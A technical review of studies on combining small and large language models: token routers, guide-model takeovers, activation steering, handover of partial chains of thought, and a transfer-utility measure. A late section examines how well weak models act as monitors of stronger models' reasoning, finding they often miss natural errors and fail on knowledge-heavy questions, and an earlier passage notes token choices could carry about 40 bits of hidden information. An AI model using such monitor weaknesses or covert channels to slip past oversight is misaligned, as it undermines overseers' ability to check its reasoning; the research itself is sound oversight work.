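Fu and colleagues use two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They produce their labels in four steps:

1. The large model writes a complete response, always choosing its most likely token.
2. The small model reads that response in one pass, and the program records which token it would have chosen at each position. Where the two choices are identical, the label is "small model".
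3. At every other position, the program substitutes the small model's token and lets the large model continue to the end of the sentence. The continuation from the large model's own token already stands in the response.
4. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the two versions. If only the expression differs, the difference is neutral, and the small model may keep its token. If the meaning, logic or conclusion differs, the difference is divergent, and the label is "large model".

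Writing "let us" instead of "let's" is a neutral difference. In one example of a divergent token, the large model writes that a square is hard to compute and rewrites the expression, while the small model starts to write out the result.

| Type of question | Tokens, all by the large model | Small model would have chosen another token | Of all tokens, divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% |
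| Programming | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% |

The large model wrote every token in this data set, and the small model only made predictions. The shares therefore measure how often the small model would depart from the large model's text, not how often it makes mistakes in text it writes itself. More than half of the mismatches were neutral, yet greedy speculative decoding would have rejected the small model's token at all of them. This supports the earlier point that many rejections reflect differences in wording.

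As a check, Fu and colleagues ran the labelling procedure live on 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved, and the mixed text reached the right answer on 16. The paper gives the small model's share of the tokens in this test as only 3 per cent, but this looks like a mistake for the large model's share. The procedure uses the large model only for divergent tokens, which made up 2.8 per cent of the mathematics data.

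If the large model continued to the end of the response in step 3, instead of the end of the sentence, the procedure would guarantee the quality of the mixed text. It would keep a small-model token only if the large model could still finish equally well from it, so by induction this would hold after every token, including the last. Stopping at the end of the sentence loses this guarantee but takes far less compute. In both versions, the label depends only on whether the *large* model can continue from the small model's token, so it doesn't measure whether the small model could have too.

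The full procedure is far too slow for ordinary use, so Fu and colleagues trained a router with 56 million parameters to predict the labels from the small model's output alone. The router takes as input the small model's final activations, 100 highest scores and chosen token. The small model's uncertainty was a good indicator of divergence, as its entropy was on average 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere.

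The small model alone answered an average of 10 per cent of questions correctly across mathematics, programming and science, compared with 50 per cent for the large model and 46 per cent for the pair. The large model wrote 11 to 15 per cent of the pair's tokens, two to three times the share labelled as divergent. Presumably the router calls the large model more often than necessary to avoid missing the tokens that matter. Routers that assigned each whole question to one model reached at most 31 per cent, even when they used more than twice as many parameters per token on average.

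Fu and colleagues also retrained the router to call the large model for every mismatch, including neutral ones. With the large model used about as often, accuracy on AIME fell from 55 to 40 per cent, because the router was calling it for differences in wording.

### One-token takeovers

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) use takeovers to find where a base model goes wrong. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. Theirs is Qwen3-0.6B-Base, guided by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. They sampled eight responses to each problem in six sets of mathematics questions.

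At each position, the program computes a disagreement score from the base model's distribution p_b and the guide's distribution p_r:

s = −Σ p_b(y) log p_r(y)

This is the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the base model's choices are, on average, under the guide's distribution. It is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions and the base model's own entropy. With the pencil probabilities, the score is 1.09, of which 0.90 is entropy and 0.19 is divergence. Two models that agreed on (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would still score 0.90. The overlap between high scores and base-model uncertainty, which Shen and colleagues present as a finding, therefore follows partly from how the score is defined.

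The gate opens only if the score passes two tests:

- It exceeds a global threshold τ. To set it, Shen and colleagues ran the base model on 500 grade-school problems and put τ at the level that only the top 3 or 5 per cent of scores exceeded.
- It exceeds λ times the average of the previous 64 scores. The factor λ is the average score above τ divided by the average of all scores. This test stops the gate from opening again and again in a stretch where every score is high.

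For the top 3 per cent on GSM8K, τ was about 0.47 and λ about 3.1. The pencil score of 1.09 would easily pass the first test, but it would pass the second only if the recent average were below 0.35.

When the gate opens, the guide samples one token from its own distribution. The base model generates the next token unless the gate opens again. The program does not change the weights or activations of either model.

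| Who writes | Takeover rate | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Takeovers at random positions | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Guide writes the opening, base model the rest | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Disagreement gate, stricter | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Disagreement gate, looser | about 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
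| Qwen3-0.6B, trained to reason, alone | – | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, the guide, alone | – | 78.1% | 87.3% |

At a takeover rate of 13 per cent, the pair did better than a reasoning-trained model of the same size as the base model. On 152 of 400 problems, the base model alone gave no correct response in eight attempts and the pair gave at least one. The reverse happened on only 3 problems.

Shen and colleagues describe the result as a 157 per cent recovery of the reasoning gap. That figure uses the last column and compares the pair with the small reasoning model. In average accuracy, the looser gate closed about 61 per cent of the gap to the guide, and the stricter gate closed about 25 per cent.

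They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the guide. The guide is the base model after further training on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so the two are the same size.

| Llama pair | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 4.6% | 21.2% |
| Takeover rate about 3% | 12.0% | 33.8% |
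| Takeover rate about 12% | 38.0% | 67.9% |
| Takeover rate about 20% | 55.4% | 76.1% |
| Guide alone | 64.8% | 81.4% |

So a better guide need not be a bigger model. But accuracy improved more slowly than with the Qwen pair. When the guide took over 3 per cent of the text, it closed only about an eighth of the accuracy gap. It had to write a fifth of the text, which is considerably more than a few decisions, to close most of the gap.

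Science questions were also harder to help with. On 50 GPQA questions, the Qwen base model's score rose from 22.5 to 37.1 per cent with a takeover rate of about 5 per cent, while the guide alone scored 63.2 per cent.

### Do a few decisions carry the advantage?

The poor result for random takeovers shows that the choice of position matters, but it exaggerates how much. Two models would usually write the same token, as they did at about 89 per cent of positions in Fu and colleagues' data, so most random takeovers change nothing. Random takeovers at 25 per cent of positions may therefore alter no more of the text than well-chosen ones at 4 per cent.

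Shen and colleagues identify the decisive tokens as planning. They classify words such as "first", "so", "but", "wait" and "check" as planning, and numbers, operators, brackets and single-letter variables as execution. Planning words made up 1.9 per cent of tokens in the base model's own responses but 33.3 per cent of takeovers, a share 17.6 times as large. Both percentages exclude tokens that the word lists could not classify, including punctuation and most ordinary words.

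The comparison also sets the base model's writing against the guide's, and a reasoning model probably writes "wait" and "so" more often wherever it is writing. Looking only at the base model's responses is fairer. In those, planning words made up 14.1 per cent of the positions with the highest disagreement, about 7.5 times their overall share. This enrichment is real, but less than half as large as in the original comparison. Two thirds of the classifiable takeover tokens were still numbers and symbols.

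Choosing a token can itself pass on information. Suppose the base model has written "168 − 45 =" and its probability is spread over several numbers. The gate then switches to the guide, which writes "123". The guide has done the subtraction, even though it wrote very few of the tokens.

In a text of 1,000 tokens, a takeover rate of 4 per cent means 40 takeovers. If each settles a choice between two continuations that the base model found equally likely, the guide passes on about 40 bits. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only 10 bits. There is no sign that guides send answers in such a code, and the subtraction example shows that no such code is needed. But a low takeover rate does not guarantee that the weaker model did most of the reasoning.

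The guide also plays a part at positions where it writes nothing, because the disagreement gate uses its probabilities at every step to help decide where takeovers occur. Shen and colleagues tested a gate that needs less compute because it uses only the base model's entropy. With takeovers at about 8 per cent of positions, average accuracy reached 65.8 per cent, and 87.2 per cent of problems were solved at least once, which matches the guide working alone. They offer this gate as a practical substitute, but it did much better than the disagreement gate did with more takeovers. The base model's entropy seems to be enough to identify useful positions for takeovers, so the guide is needed only to supply the tokens there.

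On GSM8K, much of the remaining ability was evidently already in the base model. Qwen3-0.6B-Base solved 82 per cent of the problems at least once in eight tries, but only 29.9 per cent of its responses were correct, so it seems to have needed help mainly to solve them reliably. On the AIME problems of 2025, it failed all eight tries at every problem, while takeovers at the looser setting brought accuracy to 26.7 per cent. Perhaps the base model would have solved some of those problems in a thousand tries, but these results give no evidence that it could.

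Some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning, because a single well-placed token can end a repetition loop. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the base model keeps writing an answer and starting again until it reaches the length limit.

A cleaner experiment would use a guide that differs from the base model only in its training to reason. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. When the main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and its trained version read the same text, their next-token distributions were nearly identical at more than 83 per cent of positions with one training method and more than 98 per cent with a more conservative one. As in Meng's study of rejections, the models mostly agreed on numbers and operators.

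The team then swapped tokens in both directions. As they put a small share of the trained model's choices into the base model's text, accuracy gradually rose towards the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's text lowered accuracy to the base model's level. The second result is particularly useful because a weaker model can't pass on an ability it lacks. It shows that a few poor choices can easily ruin a text written almost entirely by a good reasoner.

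Training had mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model, which also fits the idea that only a few decisions matter. When the team instead trained the same base model to imitate another model's text, its distributions changed at many more positions. So the number of decisions that matter probably depends on how the stronger model was trained.

### Steering a base model without inserting tokens

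In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) build a hybrid model in three stages. A base model writes every token, and a reasoning model only influences the base model's activations.

They first sort the reasoning model's sentences into types. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to describe each sentence's activations with a few recurring components. Each model gets 5 to 15 components, which a language model then names, for example "problem decomposition" or "performing calculations".

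Next, they find a direction in the base model's activations for each type. They run the reasoning model's texts through the base model and pick out the positions where the base model would have chosen a different token. At those positions, they train a vector V for the type and a small network that sets its strength a. Adding a × V to the base model's activations is meant to make it predict the reasoning model's token.

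During generation, both models read the text. If they prefer the same next token, the program writes it. If not, the program uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the type of step and adds the corresponding vector to the base model, which then chooses the token.

The results depended on how the reasoning model was trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, the hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap on average, while applying vectors at roughly 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. With Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for the reasoning model. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the hybrid closed only about 11 per cent of the gap.

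Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitation gives it new ones. This fits the Qwen Pilot Team's finding that imitation produces denser changes than reinforcement learning does.

This is better evidence for latent ability than any experiment with inserted tokens. A vector for "performing calculations" does not contain the number 123, so the base model has to do the subtraction itself. But the base model has help in the hybrid. The reasoning model processes the text throughout and selects the type of step, and the vectors come from training on its tokens. When Venhoff and colleagues instead picked the type at random in two of the hybrids, recovery fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. When they replaced the trained vectors with random directions, accuracy dropped below that of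 the unaided base model.

One pair of models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, appears in both studies. Steering barely changed its accuracy, which went from 45.6 to 44.0 per cent on GSM8K and from 32.3 to 33.1 per cent on MATH500. With a fifth of the tokens from the guide, Shen and colleagues reached 86.2 and 74.6 per cent on samples from the same two benchmarks. For this pair, the inserted tokens apparently gave the base model something that steering could not draw out of it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the training may have failed to find good vectors.

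The two studies also start from very different baselines. Working alone, the same Llama base model scored 16.9 per cent on GSM8K and 6.0 on MATH500 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, whereas Venhoff and colleagues measured 45.6 and 32.3 with another prompt and greedy decoding. Takeovers of 3 per cent raised the lower scores to 41.8 and 19.4, still below the base model's unaided scores in the other study. At least for this pair, a better prompt might have achieved most of what the first few per cent of takeovers did.

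## Passing a partial chain of thought to another model

With routers and takeovers, the stronger model intervenes repeatedly, so it is hard to tell which model did the reasoning. A single handover is easier to interpret because the receiver has to finish from the prefix without further help. Receivers usually do better with longer prefixes, even from an unrelated model, but some of the improvement may come from copying an answer already in the prefix.

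### The protocol

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The provider solves each problem, and the program saves its whole chain of thought.
2. The experimenter cuts the saved text at several depths.
3. The receiver gets the question with each prefix in turn, and the experimenter records how often it reaches the right answer.
4. The experimenter compares these scores with the receiver's score alone, and usually with the provider's.

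Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call the success rate in step 3 the potential of a prefix. For a question x with the right answer y*, the potential of a prefix c is

pot(c; x) = P(y = y* | x, c),

where y is the answer that the model reaches when it continues from c. They estimate it by having the model finish the same prefix 128 times.

Tests in which models continue their own text give a useful baseline. On the 2024 AIME problems, the chance of success from a growing prefix, called the potential, rose steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of correct solutions, depending on the model. In one solution, Qwen2.5-7B tried a standard inequality that was valid but too weak for the problem. The chance of success dropped sharply, although the attempt recovered. A longer prefix can therefore hurt even without a second model, so a drop in a receiver's score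 doesn't by itself mean that the receiver misunderstood the provider.

A rising score can also mislead, because an experiment that uses only successful traces would show a rising curve even if the provider and the receiver were the same model. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and that at the midpoint half of its attempts have a potential of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. The average over all attempts is still 0.5, because a model continuing its own text is the same as a model working alone. But if the experimenter keeps only the attempts that ended in the right answer, 80 per cent of them come from the better half, and the average at the midpoint becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average over successful attempts never falls as the prefix gets longer.

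Qwen3-0.6B was given the opening parts of traces by Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME problems. The first 20 per cent of a trace was enough to clearly improve its accuracy and let it solve problems it had failed before. The larger model has probably not reached the answer by that point, so Qwen3-0.6B is unlikely to have improved by copying it.

A short prefix can help a great deal if it contains the one difficult idea. A problem from the 1989 AIME asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Once the prefix contains the identity n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², the receiving model only has to substitute n = 28 to get 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

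### Does transfer work better within a family?

Models from the same family might continue each other's reasoning more easily because they share much of their training data and style. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Relay* on the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark. The providers were Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B, and the receivers were the smaller Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B.

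They cut each trace by surprise instead of length. The program adds up the log-probabilities that the provider gave to its own tokens and cuts where the running total reaches 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the final total. One token with a probability of 0.5 counts as much as about 69 tokens with a probability of 0.99, so the 25 per cent mark need not be anywhere near a quarter of the way through the text. (As printed, the formula would cut every trace after the first token, because log-probabilities are negative. The program presumably used absolute values.)

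| Prefix | Gemma-1B finishes | Llama-8B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.28% | 47.76% |
| Llama-70B, 25% | 36.16% | 42.18% |
| Llama-70B, 50% | 38.50% | 46.26% |
| Llama-70B, 75% | 41.98% | 50.06% |
| Gemma-4B, 25% | 41.76% | 43.60% |
| Gemma-4B, 50% | 49.86% | 53.24% |
| Gemma-4B, 75% | 55.26% | 63.80% |

Lu and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that family membership largely decides whether a handover succeeds. The choice of provider evidently mattered more. Llama-8B did better with prefixes from Gemma-4B than with prefixes from Llama-70B at every depth, by 1.4, 7.0 and 13.7 percentage points. Gemma-1B also did better with Gemma-4B's prefixes, by 5.6, 11.4 and 13.3 points. Gemma-4B was the more accurate provider, scoring 68.06 per cent alone against 60.80 for Llama-70B.

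Model family may still have a small effect. If it had none, both receivers should gain about equally from the switch to Gemma-4B. Gemma-1B gained about four points more than Llama-8B at the first two cuts, but half a point less at the third.

The early prefixes also made Llama-8B worse than it was alone, whichever provider wrote them. Two things may have contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects. First, Lu and colleagues used all traces, including the roughly 40 per cent of Llama-70B's that ended in a wrong answer. Second, the prompt put the unfinished reasoning in the user's message, directly after the question, rather than in the receiver's own turn. The receiver may therefore have started again from the beginning or read the fragment as part of the problem.

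*CoT-X* (2025) reports results from a larger grid of models, in which transfer was more reliable within a model series than between series. Four DeepSeek-R1 models and four Qwen3 models each served as both provider and receiver on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. However, the two series are probably related, because the sizes of the four DeepSeek models match the distilled versions that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5. DeepSeek traces also helped Qwen3 receivers more than Qwen3 traces helped DeepSeek receivers, but this difference is hard to interpret because the Qwen3 models were much better at these questions to begin with.

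*CoT-X* mostly studies a way of shortening traces in which another model summarises the provider's reasoning to fit a token limit and the receiver reads the summary. With a limit of 64 tokens, receivers averaged 52 per cent with summaries and 37 per cent with the first 64 tokens of the original. But the shortest summaries keep the conclusion and the main evidence for it, while the opening of a trace rarely contains either, so much of the gain may come from answer leakage.

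*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides the cleanest test of the family effect. It gave the same traces to two receivers, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-14B, and averaged each receiver's accuracy over prefixes of all lengths. Qwen2.5-14B did better with every group of providers, as a larger model should. On a sample of MATH problems, its advantage was 33 points with the four providers descended from Qwen models and 24 points with the other eight. On GPQA, it was 17 and 13 points. Shared ancestry thus seems to help, but the choice of provider often matters more.

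### Forced answers and free continuations

Cheng and colleagues separate copying from reasoning by comparing their force-answer and free-generation conditions. They divide each trace into ten segments of about equal length, cutting between sentences where possible, and reveal one more segment at a time. At each cut, they take five answers from the receiver and keep the most common one.

The researchers paired each of three providers with each of four receivers and tested the 12 pairs on AIME, MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic. MMLU-Pro questions depend heavily on knowledge. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the solver works out who lives in which house and owns what, and the answer is a complete grid.

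After reading a complete trace, receivers nearly matched the provider's accuracy, with average gaps of 0.2 points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic. The AIME gap was this small even though one receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solves only 16 per cent of the problems alone. But a complete trace normally contains the answer, so these gaps are weak evidence about reasoning.

The timing of the receiver's first success is more informative. For each run in which the provider was right and the receiver was right at least once, Cheng and colleagues compared the first prefix from which the receiver produced a correct answer with the first prefix that contained that answer.

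| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers' accuracy alone | 16–46% | 41–63% | 8–62% |
| Forced answers: first success before the full answer appeared | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Free continuation: first success before the full answer appeared | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5 per cent of the first correct forced answers came at or after leakage. The four receivers' accuracy curves also nearly coincided when they read the same provider, although their abilities differ widely. Both results would be expected if the receivers were copying the answer once it appeared. With free continuation, however, 88.1 per cent of first successes came before leakage. The earlier text was evidently useful to the receivers, but they had to write more before they could use it.

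Some of those early successes probably did not depend on the provider, since the receivers can solve many of the problems alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the receiver failed without a prefix but succeeded with one that did not yet contain the answer. They found 494 such cases, nearly half of the 1,080 combinations of 12 model pairs and 90 problems from three years of AIME. (Li and Goyal call a model's ability to benefit from a stronger model's reasoning in this way guidability.) Some of the 494 successes may be luck, because a receiver gets up to ten chances, one for each prefix. A fair control would give it ten attempts without a prefix.

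A language model sorted the 494 prefixes by what they contributed. The researchers checked 50 by hand and agreed with the model on 42. In 235 cases, the prefix mainly supplied an approach. For example, in a problem about a game in which players remove one or four tokens, GPT-OSS-20B had defined the losing positions and explained how to find them from smaller cases, but had not yet worked out the pattern. In 234 cases, the prefix contained a derivation. For a problem about three numbers with a + b + c = 300, the same model had reduced a long condition to 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The other 25 prefixes were mixed or unclear.

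The measure of leakage is rough. On AIME, the program searches for the correct number anywhere in the text, so it also counts a number that appears by coincidence in an earlier step. This dates some leaks too early, which makes the 94.5 per cent too high and the 88.1 per cent too low. The measure also misses answers that are almost finished. In the pencil problem, a prefix that ends in "123 ÷ 3" does not count as leaking the answer 41, though only one division is left. Many AIME problems end with a step like this, such as adding a numerator to a denominator.

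On MMLU-Pro, the receivers' forced answers differed in accuracy before they had read any of the trace, and the receivers ranked in much the same order until late in the trace. Receivers with more relevant knowledge could often pick the right option early, whatever the provider had written, so success on such questions is poor evidence of transfer.

On ZebraLogic, a receiver can be right before the whole grid has appeared in the prefix, but that doesn't mean it solved the puzzle. When forced answers first became correct, the prefix already contained 82.8 per cent of the grid's cells on average. With free continuation, the figure was only 37.7 per cent, so the receivers had to work out most of the grid. Even a forced answer allows some reasoning, because the receiver has to write out the grid and may use earlier cells to deduce later ones.

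Cheng and colleagues gave each model a fixed role, so they did not test whether a provider could answer immediately from its own partial chain of thought. This test would be useful for prefixes from which no receiver could answer correctly. If the provider could, it might have worked out something it had not written down, or it might just be the better model.

### Agreement as a signal to stop

Outside an experiment, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a program can't tell directly when a prefix has become sufficient. Cheng and colleagues suggest using agreement among receivers. Several small models read each prefix, and the provider stops once they all give the same answer. This is meant to avoid generating the rest of the reasoning with the expensive model.

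Stopping the provider when the receivers first agree is often too early. On AIME, with four receivers that had to answer immediately, this rule used 68 per cent of the provider's reasoning and gave accuracy 11.9 points below the provider's own score. A stricter rule, which requires the receivers to agree on the same answer at two consecutive prefixes, gave accuracy 1.5 points above the provider's but used 82 per cent of its reasoning. When the receivers could continue reasoning, the stricter rule gave accuracy 0.7 points below the provider's and used 74 per cent of its reasoning.

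In the forced condition, agreement is mostly a sign that the answer has appeared. With four receivers, 67 per cent of first agreements on AIME came after leakage, and under the stricter rule 92 per cent did. Part of that increase is automatic, because waiting for another segment gives the answer more time to appear.

On ZebraLogic, the stricter rule saved little. Four receivers needed 94 per cent of the provider's reasoning if they had to answer at once and 89 per cent if they could continue. These figures exclude what the receivers write themselves, so the total saving is even smaller. Agreement between models does not guarantee a correct answer, because several models can make the same mistake.

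### Transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues use the protocol to score providers. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available reasoning models on MATH, GPQA and a set of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The receivers were two small models without reasoning training, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers placed each prefix at the start of the receiver's reply and let the receiver write up to 1,024 more tokens. If it gave no usable answer, the program prompted it for one.

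The program cuts a trace after every third sentence and assigns each cut to one of 50 positions x, from 2 to 100 per cent of the trace. Let f(W, p, x) be 1 if the weak model W finishes problem p correctly from position x, and 0 otherwise. The first-order transfer utility of a provider is the average

U = (1/|X|) Σₓ (1/|S|) Σ_W (1/|Pₓ|) Σ_p f(W, p, x),

where X is the set of positions, S the set of weak models and Pₓ the set of traces with a value at x. Only traces that reached the right answer count. If a weak model fails up to the 60 per cent mark and succeeds from then on, the trace contributes about 0.4. A high score means that weak models can finish correctly from early in the text.

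A second-order score measures how evenly the first successes are spread over the 50 positions. It is the entropy of their distribution, divided by log 50 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The score is meant to penalise providers that reveal everything at one point. But the distribution covers many traces, so a provider could score well even if every trace had a single decisive sentence, as long as that sentence's position varied between traces.

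The most accurate models were not the easiest to follow. Here are seven of the 12, with their ranks in first-order transfer utility:

| Provider | Accuracy | Rank, all prefixes | Rank without leaked answers (MATH, GPQA, LSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 12, 12, 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 11, 10, 10 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 6, 9, 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3, 2, 2 |
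| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 10, 5, 11 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 2, 4, 3 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that current training produces reasoning that works well for strong models but is hard for weak ones to use. The trade-off does not hold for every model, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility.

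The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools 36 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Providers were most accurate on MATH (83 per cent on average), where transfer utility was lowest (0.45), and least accurate on GPQA (50 per cent), where it was highest (0.55). These differences between benchmarks alone produce a negative correlation. Within each benchmark, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

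The token limit may have further lowered the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility. Providers could write at most 8,192 tokens, which presumably cut off some of the most long-winded before they reached an answer. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29 per cent right, barely better than guessing among four options. Longer traces also tend to have higher transfer utility (correlation 0.68), so a limit that makes long-winded models less accurate will make accuracy and transfer utility look more opposed than they are.

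A model can also score well by stating its answer early and spending the rest of the trace checking it. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues built detectors that find where the correct answer first appears, and recalculated the scores using only prefixes that end before that point. The answer typically first appeared 87 to 89 per cent of the way through the trace, and 10 to 16 per cent of traces stated it in the first half. The new ranking was close to the old one on LSAT (correlation of 0.92) and MATH (0.87), but less so on GPQA (0.61).

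Kimi-K2-Thinking lost the most. It fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT, so much of its lead came from answers that the receivers could copy. DeepSeek-R1 is the better counterexample to a general trade-off. It came fourth in accuracy and stayed in the top three on every benchmark after the control. The detectors do make mistakes, however, and their F1 scores against human labels were between 0.70 and 0.82. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

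Traces that ended in a wrong answer provide another check on copying. If some providers scored well only because their answers were easy to copy, weak models should also copy those providers' mistakes and do especially badly. The weak models did score 33 points lower on average with wrong traces. But the providers whose correct traces helped most also tended to have the least harmful wrong traces, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.81.

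Trace length is harder to rule out as an explanation for the ranking. After a statistical correction for length, the ranking correlated with the original at 0.80 on LSAT, but at only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 581 tokens on MATH, compared with 4,471 for OpenReasoning-32B. A terse trace could score low because the model did computation it didn't write down, or because it wrote in a condensed style that a better reader would follow.

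Llama-3.3-70B, a stronger receiver, ranked the providers much as Phi-3-Mini did on samples of the same problems, with correlations of 0.92 on MATH and 0.81 on GPQA. The low-ranking traces were therefore also relatively less useful to a capable reader. But the differences between providers were usually smaller with stronger receivers, as expected if those receivers could fill in many of the gaps.

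### Can weak monitors use the same traces?

The important safety question is whether a weak model can check a strong model's reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues asked three small models to read complete traces and judge whether the reasoning was correct. Some of the faulty traces contained the providers' own errors, from problems that most of the models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro created each of the others by inserting one error into a correct trace and changing the conclusion to match.

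The table gives the rank correlation between a provider's transfer utility and the monitor's F1 score for finding that provider's faulty traces.

| Monitor | MATH, inserted | MATH, natural | LSAT, inserted | LSAT, natural | GPQA, inserted | GPQA, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.06 | −0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.84 | 0.14 | −0.30 | 0.36 | −0.63 | −0.35 |
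| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.61 | 0.38 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.46 |

Transfer utility predicted Phi-3-Mini's success on MATH well, and most of the relationship remained after correcting for length (0.75 for inserted errors and 0.58 for natural ones). Phi-3-Mini scored nearly as well on GPT-OSS-120B's inserted errors (0.83) as on Kimi-K2-Thinking's (0.93), but on natural errors it scored only 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking. A monitor that performs well on inserted errors may therefore miss many natural ones.

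Checking a written calculation can be much easier than producing one. Phi-3-Mini solved only 21 per cent of the MATH problems on its own, but it told correct traces from traces with inserted errors about 87 per cent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of trace.

The relationship did not hold for every monitor. With OLMo-3-7B, it was strong only for inserted errors on MATH, and with Llama-3.2-1B it was often negative. Llama-3.2-1B was no better than chance at judging MATH traces, so its MATH results mean little. On GPQA, all three monitors were close to chance. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a weak model can recheck the arithmetic or logic written in a trace, but can't verify a scientific fact it hasn't learned, however clearly the provider writes it.

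## How models respond to misleading or helpful text placed in their reasoning

In the handovers described so far, the prefix dealt with the right problem, and the receiver could often have solved it alone. Li and Goyal tested two harder cases. Recoverability is how often a model still solves a problem after misleading text appears in its reasoning. Guidability is how often it solves a problem beyond its own ability when given a stronger model's correct partial reasoning. Recoverability varied greatly between models, but guidability in mathematics was low for all of them. The low guidability seems to conflict with the finding that complete chains of thought transfer almost perfectly, but the studies used different problems and gave the receiver different amounts of text.

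### The recoverability test

The test has four steps:

1. Pick a question that the model answers correctly on its own, and save its chain of thought.
2. Keep the first 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of that text, ending at a full sentence.
3. Take a chain of thought that the same model wrote for a different question, and keep its first 20 per cent.
4. Join the two pieces with the words "Wait. Let me think", put them in the model's open reasoning block, and let the model continue.

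The model recovers if it then answers the original question correctly. Since it wrote both pieces itself, the test measures robustness rather than transfer between models. Li and Goyal chose this design because a model that continues from the inserted text will answer incorrectly, so nobody has to check that text for errors. The text may contain none, and a model that fails presumably usually answers a different question reasonably.

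The study covered 15 open-weight models from 2025, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The fairest comparison uses 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight of its attempts. Mean recoverability was 74.9 per cent on these problems and 59.1 per cent on shared coding problems, which 14 of the models attempted.

| Model | Mathematics benchmarks, unaided | Recoverability, mathematics | Text inserted at the very start | The same, with the model's opening paragraph kept | Recoverability, code |
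|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8% | 88.0% | 71.5% | 99.0% | 74.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 46.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% | 40.7% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 89.0% | 40.6% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
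| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% | – |

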